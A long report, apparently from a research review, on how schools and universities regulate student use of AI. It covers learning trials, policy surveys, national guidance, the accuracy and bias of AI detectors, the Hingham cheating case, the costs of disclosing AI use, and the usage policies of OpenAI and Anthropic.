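For coding, the evidence supports instructors who are stricter with beginners. In a trial by Chen and colleagues (2026), beginners with ChatGPT did well on a programming task without understanding their solutions any better. The trial included only 24 students.

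The other half of the principle, that AI is fine as long as it supports learning, is less well supported. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor with 6,997 American middle school students. The tutor gave hints and explanations, the kind of help a cautious school might want, but the students practiced more slowly, answered fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found better results among 211 American undergraduates, who learned more about an unfamiliar topic with AI than with traditional resources and kept the advantage a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mostly asked for explanations than among those who had AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

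The trials don't fully support Samuels's claim that struggle "is learning". Cao and colleagues (2026) found that college students who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Another trial found no significant learning benefit from making students attempt a task before AI would help. Students may need to do the thinking themselves, but that doesn't mean every delay or difficulty is good for them.

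Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The largest gain in a randomized trial at this level falls under that exception, because Google co-authored the study. In the trial, which involved 1,423 seventh and eighth graders in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini model raised mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two studies of American sixth graders who used a reading and writing tool called Coursemojo also found higher scores on state tests, but the researchers did not assign students to the tool at random.

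Reviews that report only positive findings also deserve suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in the research.

The evidence fits the rules for teachers less well. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers in Türkiye an AI assistant for a semester, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students. The teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores did not change overall, but they fell among students of weaker teachers. But Meyer and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in writing between German students who got feedback from GPT-4 and those who got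 it from their teachers, in a study of 391 students.

One trial found harm from a use that most rules treat as safe, and another found no harm from a use close to the grading that New York forbids. The ban on grading can still make sense, because its main purpose is to keep a person answerable for the result. But the findings suggest that the requirement to review AI lesson plans matters more than its place in the least risky category implies.

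The maturity principle has the least evidence for the youngest children, who face the strictest rules. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that AI's effects can vary with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. But none of the studies of students' own AI use in the Stanford review identifies participants younger than fifth grade. The trials so far don't show whether a seven-year-old learning to read would be much more vulnerable to substitution than the Turkish teenagers were, or would benefit from a patient tutor.

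## Do school AI rules converge?

School AI rules are more alike in who decides, and how, than in what students may do. Most require students to get a teacher's permission, and many require them to disclose their AI use. But two American districts picked at random will usually differ in how freely students may use AI, even though the same few principles seem to explain most rules.

Rules can converge on an outcome, a form or a reason. They converge on an outcome if they allow and forbid the same uses. They converge on a form if they use the same procedure, such as asking the teacher, disclosing AI use or answering for the AI's errors. They converge on a reason if they have the same justification.

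Schools that agree on a rule may not agree on the reasons for it. Suppose two schools ban chatbots for essays, one to protect students' writing practice and the other because the chatbot's maker keeps whatever students type. The second school might lift its ban if it found a chatbot that stored nothing, but the first would not.

### 122 districts and schools

The AI School Policy Database is the most direct evidence on outcomes in American schools. *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) reports how the database's makers sorted the public documents of 122 districts and schools in 38 states into five levels.

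| Level | What the policy does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouraged | Promotes AI, teaches students about it and gives them open access | 3.3% |
| 2. Guided integration | Defines approved uses in a formal framework | 27.9% |
| 3. Teacher-directed | Allows AI only if the teacher authorizes it | 44.3% |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits AI tightly and stresses penalties | 17.2% |
| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI, with no way for students to get permission | 7.4% |

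Two policies picked at random have about a 31% chance of being at the same level (the sum of the squared shares, 0.001 + 0.078 + 0.196 + 0.030 + 0.005), compared with 20% if policies were spread evenly over the five levels. The chance that they are exactly one level apart is 2 × (0.009 + 0.124 + 0.076 + 0.013), or about 44%. So two policies are within one level of each other about 75% of the time, compared with 52% for an even spread.

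The policies cluster, but these figures probably overstate how much they agree on outcomes. In almost two-thirds of the pairs that share a level, both policies are at Level 3, where the district leaves the outcome to teachers, so the two districts could have opposite rules in every classroom. A gap of one level can also matter a lot to a student, since Level 4 may allow AI with a teacher's permission and Level 5 never does.

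The scale also mixes how much a policy allows with how well the district is organized. Level 2 requires a formal framework and training for students and staff, so a district with a one-paragraph policy allowing AI wouldn't qualify. New York City would be hard to place because it has both a detailed framework and a moratorium.

The sample is not random, and it excludes districts that published nothing. With about three organizations per state, averages such as 5.0 for Texas and 4.5 for Florida may rest on very few policies. Britten also favors adoption, calling the most open districts "daring to lead" and prohibition "a holding pattern". That preference is a reason for caution about Britten's suggestion that many bans reflect uncertainty rather than a deliberate choice, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

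Esbenshade and colleagues found similar results in a survey of mathematics and science teachers. Among teachers whose schools had some guidelines, 41% reported restricted use by both teachers and students, 22% use in certain subjects or grades, 18% use by teachers only, and 17% full encouragement. Two of these teachers picked at random would report the same approach about 28% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected if the four approaches were equally common.

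### One university over five semesters

At one small private university, instructors seem to have moved away from complete bans on AI, but part of the change came from the form they had to fill in. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) tracked more than 3,300 syllabi there from autumn 2023 to autumn 2025.

| Semester | Only prohibit AI | Prohibit some uses, allow or require others |
|---|---|---|
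| Autumn 2023 | 57% | Not an option |
| Spring 2024 | 52% | Not an option |
| Autumn 2024 | 32% | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | 18% |
| Autumn 2025 | 23% | 36% |

In the first year, instructors had to choose one statement for the whole course: AI is prohibited, permitted or required. From autumn 2024 they described prohibited, allowed and required uses separately, and could fill in all three. An instructor who banned AI for essays but didn't mind it for practice questions might have chosen "prohibited" in spring and been counted as mixed by autumn, without changing their mind. The share of syllabi with at least some prohibition stayed between 50% and 60% throughout.

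The later drop, from 34% to 23%, is better evidence of a real change because the options stayed the same. But the university had added a paragraph to the standard syllabus text encouraging "thoughtful use" of AI, which may have influenced some instructors. Still, policies at the Texas university that Chirikov studied also loosened, without a mandate, so the form probably doesn't explain the whole change.

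The university got more of its instructors to include an AI policy in their syllabi. Coders found 107 syllabi without one in the first semester and 23 in the last, although the university offered more courses by then. The policies themselves became more varied, as more courses set different AI rules for different assignments. The number of courses that required AI for some of their work rose from 14 to 79, though the number of syllabi analyzed also grew by more than half.

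Anyone comparing school rules faces the same problem as the university's coders. Instructors who look polarized when they must choose between banning AI and permitting it look moderate when they can write a sentence about each assignment.

### California

AI rules in five large California districts converged only partly. *How Are School Districts in California Responding to ChatGPT?* compared documents from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego, Oakland and Fresno. It found a shift from bans toward support for classroom use, but "significant variation" in teachers' roles, the handling of risk and how developed the policies were. The districts have the same state laws and guidance, so the differences probably come from local decisions. Los Angeles has since moved back toward restriction with its 2026 moratorium.

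Californian schools seem to agree most about the extremes. According to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, asking AI to explain a calculus problem may count as studying, while pasting in an AI-written essay is most likely cheating. Districts across the state are now trying to define the cases in between.

Teachers' approaches to AI can differ widely within one school, which a database that recorded only the district's policy would not show. In Abridged's *All in or banned?*, a tenth grader at C.K. McClatchy High School in Sacramento reports that her teachers tell students not to use AI at all, and that she couldn't ask them how to use it ethically. Her principal calls the school a "mixed bag" of comfort levels with AI.

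### China, England and Australia

China sets national limits by age, while England and Australia leave more to schools and states. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) bars primary students from using open-ended content generation on their own, though their teachers may use it in class. Middle school students may do some analysis of the logic of AI-generated content, and high school students may explore how the technology works. Students of all ages should not use AI in exams or simply copy its output into homework. Local authorities are supposed to keep a list of tools schools may use.

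The Chinese guide and New York's rules both restrict young children most, and both keep AI from making the final decision on assessment. But the Chinese guide lets students confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under the supervision of teachers and parents. It also lets schools use AI to analyze students' behavior and warn of psychological crises. New York put counseling and behavior monitoring on its red list. The view that care must come from a person is therefore less widespread than the American rules alone would suggest.

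The guide bars teachers from using AI to answer students' questions directly. It even makes an exception for regions short of teachers, which may use "AI-powered digital teachers" to do so, apparently because replacing a teacher matters less where students would otherwise have none.

Practice in China may be looser than the guide. *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a sixth grader at a primary school in Shenyang who checks her mathematics with the chatbot Doubao. The report doesn't present this as a problem, though checking an answer may not count as open-ended generation. China is also making AI a bigger part of schooling. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) describes a new framework that adds AI literacy to the evaluation of students, with a focus on hands-on experience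 for primary schools.

England's official position leaves most decisions to schools. The Department for Education set out its policy for schools and colleges in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023, revised August 2025). In April 2026, the education minister Olivia Bailey summarized it as allowing staff and students to use AI after weighing the benefits and risks in their own setting (Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*). The government also sets safety standards for AI products.

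This has not settled the matter in England. School leaders told a parliamentary committee in September that they were struggling to respond to AI, according to *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026) in Tes, a magazine for teachers. Two months later another minister, Paul Waugh, said schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). His remark, though not a rule, is hard to reconcile with a policy of having each school weigh the benefits for itself.

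Australia's education ministers published a national framework of principles for AI in schools in October 2023, and states, territories and non-government school systems began applying it in 2024, according to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*. The framework is firmest on privacy. It requires schools to use AI only in ways that "prohibit the sale of student data", as quoted in the department's *AI framework for schools released*.

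New South Wales has since changed the assessments themselves, making work done at home count for less. The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) limits schools to one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's final school qualification. The task may count for no more than 15% of the school-based assessment. Most American rules instead set out how students may use AI at home, though the two approaches may serve the same purpose.

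Without detailed national rules, schools in neighboring New Zealand differ a lot in how they approach AI. The Education Review Office, which evaluates schools for the government, found that about three-quarters of schools had no strategic approach to AI, "leading to a lot of variation" (*Most NZ principals, teachers, students using AI*, 2026). It called for a national framework.

### Do the rules share reasons?

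The rules in these countries differ more than the reasons officials give for them. China's guide warns that students who rely on AI for creative work may lose their own thought and perspective. In England, Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads the exams regulator Ofqual, called "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential (Tes, *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools*, 2026). New Zealand's chief review officer said that AI can "do the thinking for" students. All three are concerned that AI will replace students' own thinking, as Kamar Samuels was when he announced New York's moratorium.

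Reasons for bringing AI into schools also overlap. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of American state documents mention jobs or workforce skills, often with phrases such as Oklahoma's "AI-driven future". The Chinese guide also cites preparing students for an age of AI, but adds national competitiveness and self-reliance in science and technology.

Reasons vary more among instructors. The National Communication Association's *What are we telling our students about AI?* (2025) summarizes a study of 92 syllabi that American instructors volunteered. Of these, 51 warned that AI can be inaccurate, 32 warned about bias or discrimination, and only 16 raised integrity concerns such as plagiarism, whereas nearly all state documents discuss academic integrity. The instructors agreed more on whether to allow AI than on these warnings, with 52 syllabi allowing restricted use and another 27 encouraging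 use within limits.

The same reason can also lead to different rules. One instructor told Mehreen and colleagues that a ban suits courses where AI works against the learning goals, while courses that prepare students for the workplace should teach them to use it well. Another objected to AI summaries in a reading and writing course because they bypass the skills the course teaches. Both instructors were applying the substitution principle, so people who set different rules may still agree on principles.

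### Intuition, templates or deferral?

School AI rules may agree because people share an intuition, because schools copied the same text, or because schools left the hard question to teachers. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern in the rules.

| Explanation | Where agreement should appear |
|---|---|
| Shared intuition | Among people who wrote their rules separately, and on specific uses |
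| Copied templates | Among institutions with the same supplier, in wording as well as substance |
| Leaving it to teachers | In district and university policies, but not between classrooms |

Copying explains much of the shared wording. Memon and colleagues found 88 nearly identical sentences across the state documents, in addition to the phrases that states took from TeachAI's template. Schools in the Australian state of Victoria also downloaded, reposted and adapted guidelines that Furze had written for a fictional school, as he recalls in *Three years on* (2026).

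But states don't seem to copy everything from one another. State guidance cites other states' work 61 times, and only eight of those citations involve reusing the material. On average, two states share about one in eight of their combined sources, and neighbors are no more alike than distant states.

Districts also seldom cite state guidance. Only 15.6% of the policies in Britten's sample do, although 63% of the organizations are in states that have it. This low rate is weak evidence against copying, because a board can adopt state text without citing it or buy its policy from a company. Templates also explain similarities in the form of policies better than similarities in what they permit, since many templates leave the permitted uses blank.

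Leaving the decision to teachers probably explains most of the apparent consensus, including the agreement among all 101 universities that students should check with their instructor. Programming instructors in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) said that without institutional rules, they wrote their own for each course, and students had to keep track of a different policy in every class. One instructor said this caused "lots of confusion".

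Deferring to teachers can still be a considered choice, though a district can also write "ask your teacher" with no further guidance merely to postpone an argument. Under the substitution principle, the teacher who set a task is the best person to judge which parts AI may do. A district that has thought this through might give teachers criteria, set a default for when they give no instructions, and check whether students face contradictory rules.

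Shared intuition best explains why policies agree about essays. The Texas instructors wrote their own policies, and most of those that mention drafting or revising ban AI for those tasks. Two randomly chosen policies that mention drafting or revising would agree about 67% of the time. The figure is 72% for proofreading, where most policies allow AI, and 55% for reasoning and problem-solving, close to the 50% expected if policies were evenly split.

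American teenagers also agree more about using AI for essays than for math. Templates can't easily explain this, since few teenagers will have read one, though some may be repeating what their teachers told them. New Zealand's evaluators found that two in five secondary students had used AI for assessments in ways they knew they shouldn't. These students recognize a norm, but they too may have learned it from a school rule.

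A better test would be to ask teachers in many districts to judge the same ten cases, such as a student who has AI outline an essay or find a mistake in a proof. If teachers share an intuition, their answers should agree regardless of their district's template. If templates matter most, they should agree mainly with teachers whose districts use the same one. If districts have only postponed the disagreement, two teachers in the same school may differ almost as much as two in distant districts.

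Agreement on rules is also easier to interpret when people draft them alone before discussing them. Langreo (2026), in *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*, reports that 98 high school students from all 50 states spent three days in Boston in July 2026 writing and voting on an AI framework for schools. Because they debated the framework together, it is closer to one observation than to 98. If each student had first written a rule alone, the drafts could have shown how much they agreed before the debate.

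Changes to templates are another way to test whether boards believe in the rules they adopt. If a supplier switched its standard clause from "ask first" to "allowed unless the teacher objects", boards with no strong view would probably accept the new text. Boards that restored the old wording would show that they preferred it.

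## What happens when rules depend on disclosure and trust?

Disclosure rules can leave students who follow them worse off than students who don't. People tend to trust someone less after learning that AI helped with their work, and instructors rarely have good evidence against students who don't disclose it.

### Why AI use is hard to observe

A teacher usually sees only the finished work. If a student gets an outline from a chatbot and then writes every sentence herself, her essay looks much like one she planned alone. To enforce a rule against AI outlines, the teacher can look for traces of AI in the essay, watch students write, or ask them what they did.

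Supervision seems to limit the grade inflation linked to AI. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports that at the Texas university Chirikov studied, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of work that AI could do. The inflation came from homework, and in-person exams showed less of it. But Chirikov told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that supervised exams test only a narrow group of skills. For example, a two-hour history exam can't test how well a student does three weeks of research with letters in an archive.

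Schools get little official help detecting AI use. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) reports that few state documents include concrete strategies to prevent or detect cheating. Some American universities are also turning away from detection software, according to *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026). Teachers often have only the student's word about whether they used AI.

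### How accurate are AI detectors?

AI detectors use patterns in a text to estimate whether AI wrote it, and their accuracy varies widely. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research at the University of Chicago, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, a commercial detector. Open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human writing. All three commercial tools in the study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

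*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available AI detectors on academic texts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT's release. Binoculars flagged almost none of them as AI-written, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, RoBERTa 93% and Log-rank all of them. After professional editors polished the texts, some detectors rated them more likely to be AI-written and others less likely, although the writers and content were the same. The study did not include the commercial products that many schools buy, so it is mainly evidence against using free tools.

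Commercial detectors are less likely to flag human writing as AI-generated. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used GPTZero to check nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. However, keeping false alarms this low means that a detector will miss more AI text.

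Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a hypothetical college checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The detector would flag 400 AI essays and 95 human ones, so about one accusation in five would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the human essays, about one accusation in forty would be wrong.

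Detectors also estimate whether AI wrote a text, while most school rules cover how a student used AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* warns that most detectors struggle with essays that people and AI write together, which are the usual kind in a course that allows AI proofreading but forbids AI drafting. If AI only supplied the outline, the essay may contain no AI text to detect.

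### Who gets wrongly accused?

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Nobody could check whether the accusations were false, and teachers' suspicions may have led to as many of the accusations as software did.

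Chambers and Kelley tested a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums, and the gap remained when they compared passages of equal length. The detector dates from 2019, and not everyone who posts in those forums is autistic, so this is weak evidence about current products. The result fits the experience of an autistic student who thought her professor had accused her because of her "formulaic" style.

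The evidence conflicts on whether AI detectors flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. An influential 2023 study found that they did, but Isley and colleagues found no such difference with GPTZero. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers.

A teacher who distrusts detection software and relies on instinct may make more mistakes. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether AI had written a set of essays. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely written by AI, GPTZero classified 68% as AI-generated, so people had probably written many of the rest.

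### A court case in Hingham, Massachusetts

In December 2023, officials at Hingham High School decided that two students had cheated on an advanced history project. The students were allowed to use AI to brainstorm topics and find sources. But they had pasted in AI text, including citations to nonexistent books, one of them by a "Jane Doe", according to Libertarian Guide's *Court Refuses to Set Aside Discipline of Student for Submitting AI-Generated Assignment*.

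Dale and Jennifer Harris, the parents of one student, sued. The Washington Times (2024) reports that they argued the school's handbook for that year did not mention AI. They asked a federal court to make the school raise their son's grade for the year to a B, clear his record and stop calling what he did cheating.

On November 20, 2024, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused a family's request to change a student's grade in an AI cheating case. Gizmodo reports that he found an English teacher had given a lesson on academic integrity and AI in the first week of a class the student attended, and had sent out written instructions. He saw no sign that teachers had been "hasty", according to The 74's *Judge rebuffs family's bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024), and found that the family had been able to give their side.

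The Hingham Anchor's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* reports that Levenson also thought federal courts should not set aside school administrators' decisions. According to the law firm LCW's summary, an order against the school could undermine teachers' authority and encourage lawsuits over routine discipline. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, points out that the ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue.

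The school had unusually strong evidence, because a student can't have read a book that doesn't exist. The ruling is therefore less helpful to a school whose only evidence is a detector score or a teacher's hunch. But it suggests that a teacher's clear instructions can make up for a handbook that omits AI.

### Interviews about the rules

Mehreen and colleagues found nine recurring rules in university documents and interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors about them. They recruited students through several university mailing lists and chose 20 of the 179 who responded to get a mix of subjects, degree levels and AI habits. The instructors came from universities across the United States and already had AI policies for their courses. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, each participant picked three or four rules that seemed relevant, confusing or hard to follow, and both groups picked disclosure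 most often.

Rules that treat AI use as misconduct led some students to hide it. One student, discussing the rule against passing off AI content as one's own, admitted, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself." This student expected instructors to see people who disclosed AI use as "lazy" and mark them down. Another avoided asking an instructor for permission, partly because they feared being told no while everyone else was using AI.

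Some students broke a rule while still caring about its purpose. One used AI in a course that banned it but never copied the AI's text, and considered the work "all my own". This student had apparently replaced the instructor's rule with a personal one against copying.

Students mostly accepted the rule that makes them accountable for errors in AI output, and several already checked what AI gave them. The rule doesn't require them to admit anything. One instructor who uses it grades work the same way whether an error came from the student or from AI. A student recalled a different instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made reporting that use a routine part of the work.

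Mehreen and colleagues conclude that a rule's wording can change how students act. The interviews make this plausible but can't prove it, because nobody compared similar students under different wordings. An accountability rule may also be easier to accept because it forbids so little. Students who think an instructor dislikes AI might hide their AI use under either rule.

Students found a short disclosure easier than marking every AI-written passage or handing in a full chat history. But four instructors said short disclosures can describe very different uses of AI in the same uninformative sentence. "I used ChatGPT" could mean it corrected some commas or wrote the conclusion. As one instructor put it, "it's just not enough to say I use the tool." A longer account would be more useful to the instructor, but it would take the student more time and give the instructor more to criticize.

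Instructors had few ways to check these statements. One instructor, whose university tells staff not to use detectors, called enforcement "a trust situation". Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure statements, likewise described an "honour" system with no verification. Several preferred to keep their statements vague, and one would mention AI "only [...] if it was substantial".

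### What does disclosure cost?

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. People were still trusted less when they said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it.

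The journal that published the experiments reports in *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* that the penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A school therefore can't remove it by making everyone disclose. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to people still expecting human effort in writing and thinking, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate. In a follow-up experiment, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, disclosing AI use made people seem less committed and less authentic.

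Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, so Schilke and Reimann (2025) suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that being upfront may still be the better policy. Whether this holds for a student depends on how likely exposure is.

The experiments measured trust, but a student may care more about the grade. In interviews with 33 academics in southern China, some said they marked down students they believed had used AI, even where the assessment allowed it. One suggested that a student who produced equally good work without AI deserved a higher grade. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* (2025), academics changed their minds when interviewers pointed out that the guidelines permitted declared AI use, but there may be no one to remind them when they are marking essays.

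The admissions study estimated a similar penalty. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6-point lower chance of admission, after Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality and hundreds of other characteristics. The program did not screen essays for AI, but admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Because the program banned AI, they may have been punishing what they saw as a broken promise. Applicants who used AI may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

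Teachers face a similar problem when they disclose their own AI use. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), teachers expected students to discount feedback that AI had helped with. The study recommends that teachers state what they checked and changed, since an AI label alone doesn't show that work. This would give students better information, but Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that it won't fully restore their trust.

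### An expected-cost example

Suppose a course allows AI editing if students disclose it. The example below uses invented numbers and measures losses in points on an essay marked out of 100.

| What the student does | Chance of losing points | Points lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI and discloses it | 50%, because half of instructors mark such work down | 6 | 3 |
| Uses AI and hides it | 2%, the chance of getting caught | 50 | 1 |
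| Doesn't use AI | 1%, the chance of a false accusation | 50 | 0.5 |

Both students who use AI get the same help, but the one who discloses it expects to lose three times as many points. Disclosing loses fewer points on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 6%, because 6% of the 50-point penalty equals the 3 points lost by disclosing.

The school could instead raise the penalty. At a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points, which is more than the essay is worth, so the school would need to fail students in the whole course or suspend them. A 150-point penalty would also triple the expected loss for students who never used AI, to 1.5 points.

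Fairer marking would work better, and it wouldn't raise the risk for innocent students. If only one instructor in ten marked down disclosed editing, students would lose an average of 0.6 points by disclosing it and would still lose 1 by hiding it.

The example leaves out conscience, which matters a lot. Many students would disclose their AI use even if they lost a few points for it, so the rule takes points from the most scrupulous students. When King's Business School in London put a mandatory declaration on its forms, 74% of students who had used AI did not declare it, according to QS Insights Magazine. Some may have been unsure what counted, since the school was still working out how students used AI.

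### How often do students break the rules?

Surveys suggest that a minority of students knowingly break AI rules, though the figures depend heavily on the question asked. Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. The other three surveys are from the United Kingdom. Times Higher Education reported two of them, a YouGov poll in *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* (2025) and an Edinburgh Napier University study in *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). The third is HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), with results in The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026).

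| Source | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chirikov and colleagues, 2024 | 95,000+ students | At least 9% of AI users had cheated with it |
| YouGov, 2025 | 1,027 undergraduates | One in seven had submitted work that AI partly or wholly produced |
| HEPI, 2026 | 1,054 undergraduates | 12% had put AI text in assessed work, up from 3% in 2024 |
| Edinburgh Napier, 2026 | 6,000+ students | 67% of AI users would not use it on an assessment if told not to; 5.2% of habitual users do so mostly or always when it is forbidden |
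| Isley and colleagues, 2025 cycle | Applicants to one master's program | 56% submitted a mainly AI-written essay despite a ban |

The YouGov and HEPI figures include AI text that instructors may have allowed. Chirikov's figure is probably lower than the current rate, because it is more than two years old and counts only students who recognized that what they did was forbidden. Cheating was more common among daily AI users (26%) than monthly users (7%). Frequent use may lead to cheating, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more.

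The applicants broke their rule far more often than students in the surveys admit to breaking theirs, even though each applicant had signed a statement that they had not used AI. This may partly be because software measured the applicants' AI use, so the count didn't depend on anyone admitting it. Applicants also have a lot at stake and no relationship with the people who read their essays.

Six in ten American teenagers believe that students at their school regularly use AI to cheat, according to Education Week. This belief can weaken a rule. One student interviewed by Mehreen and colleagues answered "no" when asked whether students would obey a complete ban, having seen classmates get away with using AI and earn better grades.

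### Trust between students and teachers

Disclosure rules depend on trust between teachers and students. The teacher has to believe the student's account of how they used AI, and the student has to believe that the teacher won't hold it against them. This is separate from trusting AI, so making AI more accurate doesn't help.

Better AI may make teachers more suspicious, because an unusually polished essay could come from hard work or a chatbot. *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (Prothero, 2026) covers a report on how AI can fuel such mistrust. A teacher's questions may leave a student who wrote every word feeling wronged, but a teacher who doesn't ask may later feel deceived.

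Students' willingness to disclose AI use depends partly on how teachers behave. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026) found that students learning academic English were more willing to report AI use if they felt safe in the class, considered the policy fair and heard their teacher describe AI as a legitimate tool. Students with little confidence could still be reluctant. One student in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) worried that after a disclosure "the teacher might check your assignment more carefully".

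Teachers can reduce that worry by explaining in advance how disclosed use will affect the grade. Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson, who interviewed the academics in China, propose taking off marks only if AI kept students from showing what the task assesses. A language student could then lose marks for having AI write a composition, while a history student who disclosed permitted AI proofreading would not. Classmates who heard about it would have less reason to hide their own use.

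## How do AI companies' usage policies compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid students to cheat with their products, but leave schools to decide what counts as cheating. Their policies are closer to schools' rules on serious decisions, such as admissions and expulsions, which a person has to review. The biggest conflict is over what the software does when a student types in a homework question and nobody has given it the teacher's rule.

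A usage policy sets out what people may do with a company's products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect eight days earlier, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Google made a major revision to its older *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* in December 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024).

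| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | School rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic dishonesty | Banned, but not defined | No submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" | No claiming that a human alone made AI content, in order to deceive | Depends on the task and the teacher |
| Decisions about students | Human review of high-stakes actions in education | Qualified reviewer for admissions, decisive exams and misconduct findings | Human supervision in high-risk domains; education is not among the examples | A person decides; some districts also ban AI grading |
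| Minors | Protection from harmful content | Extra guidelines for products that serve minors | Gemini open to school accounts of all ages | Some set limits by grade |
| Disclosure | No general duty | People must learn that AI contributed to a high-risk decision about them | Only the ban on deception above | Students often have to report AI use |
| Enforcement | Company can cut off access; users can appeal | Company can warn, limit or cut off users | Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse | Teachers and administrators, through grades and discipline |

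### Cheating

OpenAI bans using its services for "academic dishonesty" but doesn't define the term, so what counts depends on the school's rules. A student who has ChatGPT outline an essay breaks OpenAI's policy only if the syllabus forbids AI outlines.

Anthropic puts its rule in a list of fraudulent practices that also includes phishing and fake IDs. Read literally, the rule covers only people who neither have permission nor give attribution. Suppose a teacher bans AI, and a student hands in an essay written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with a note on the cover admitting it. The student has broken the teacher's rule but perhaps not Anthropic's, because the note gives attribution. The word "proper" might let Anthropic interpret its rule more strictly.

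All three companies' rules are about honest authorship. None of them covers substitution, which explains more of the school rules than honest authorship does, so if a teacher lets students use AI for everything, nobody violates a usage policy even if the students learn nothing.

### Decisions about students

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking applicants, suspending or expelling students, and finding them guilty of academic misconduct. It also includes grading exams that determine admission, graduation or a license, unless the exams are multiple-choice. In these cases, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" what the AI recommends and have the authority to change it. The school must also tell the student that it used AI.

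These requirements would apply to a school that asks Claude whether AI wrote an essay and punishes the student based on the answer, but not to a teacher who lets Claude grade a weekly quiz. In New York City, that teacher would be breaking the district's rule but not Anthropic's.

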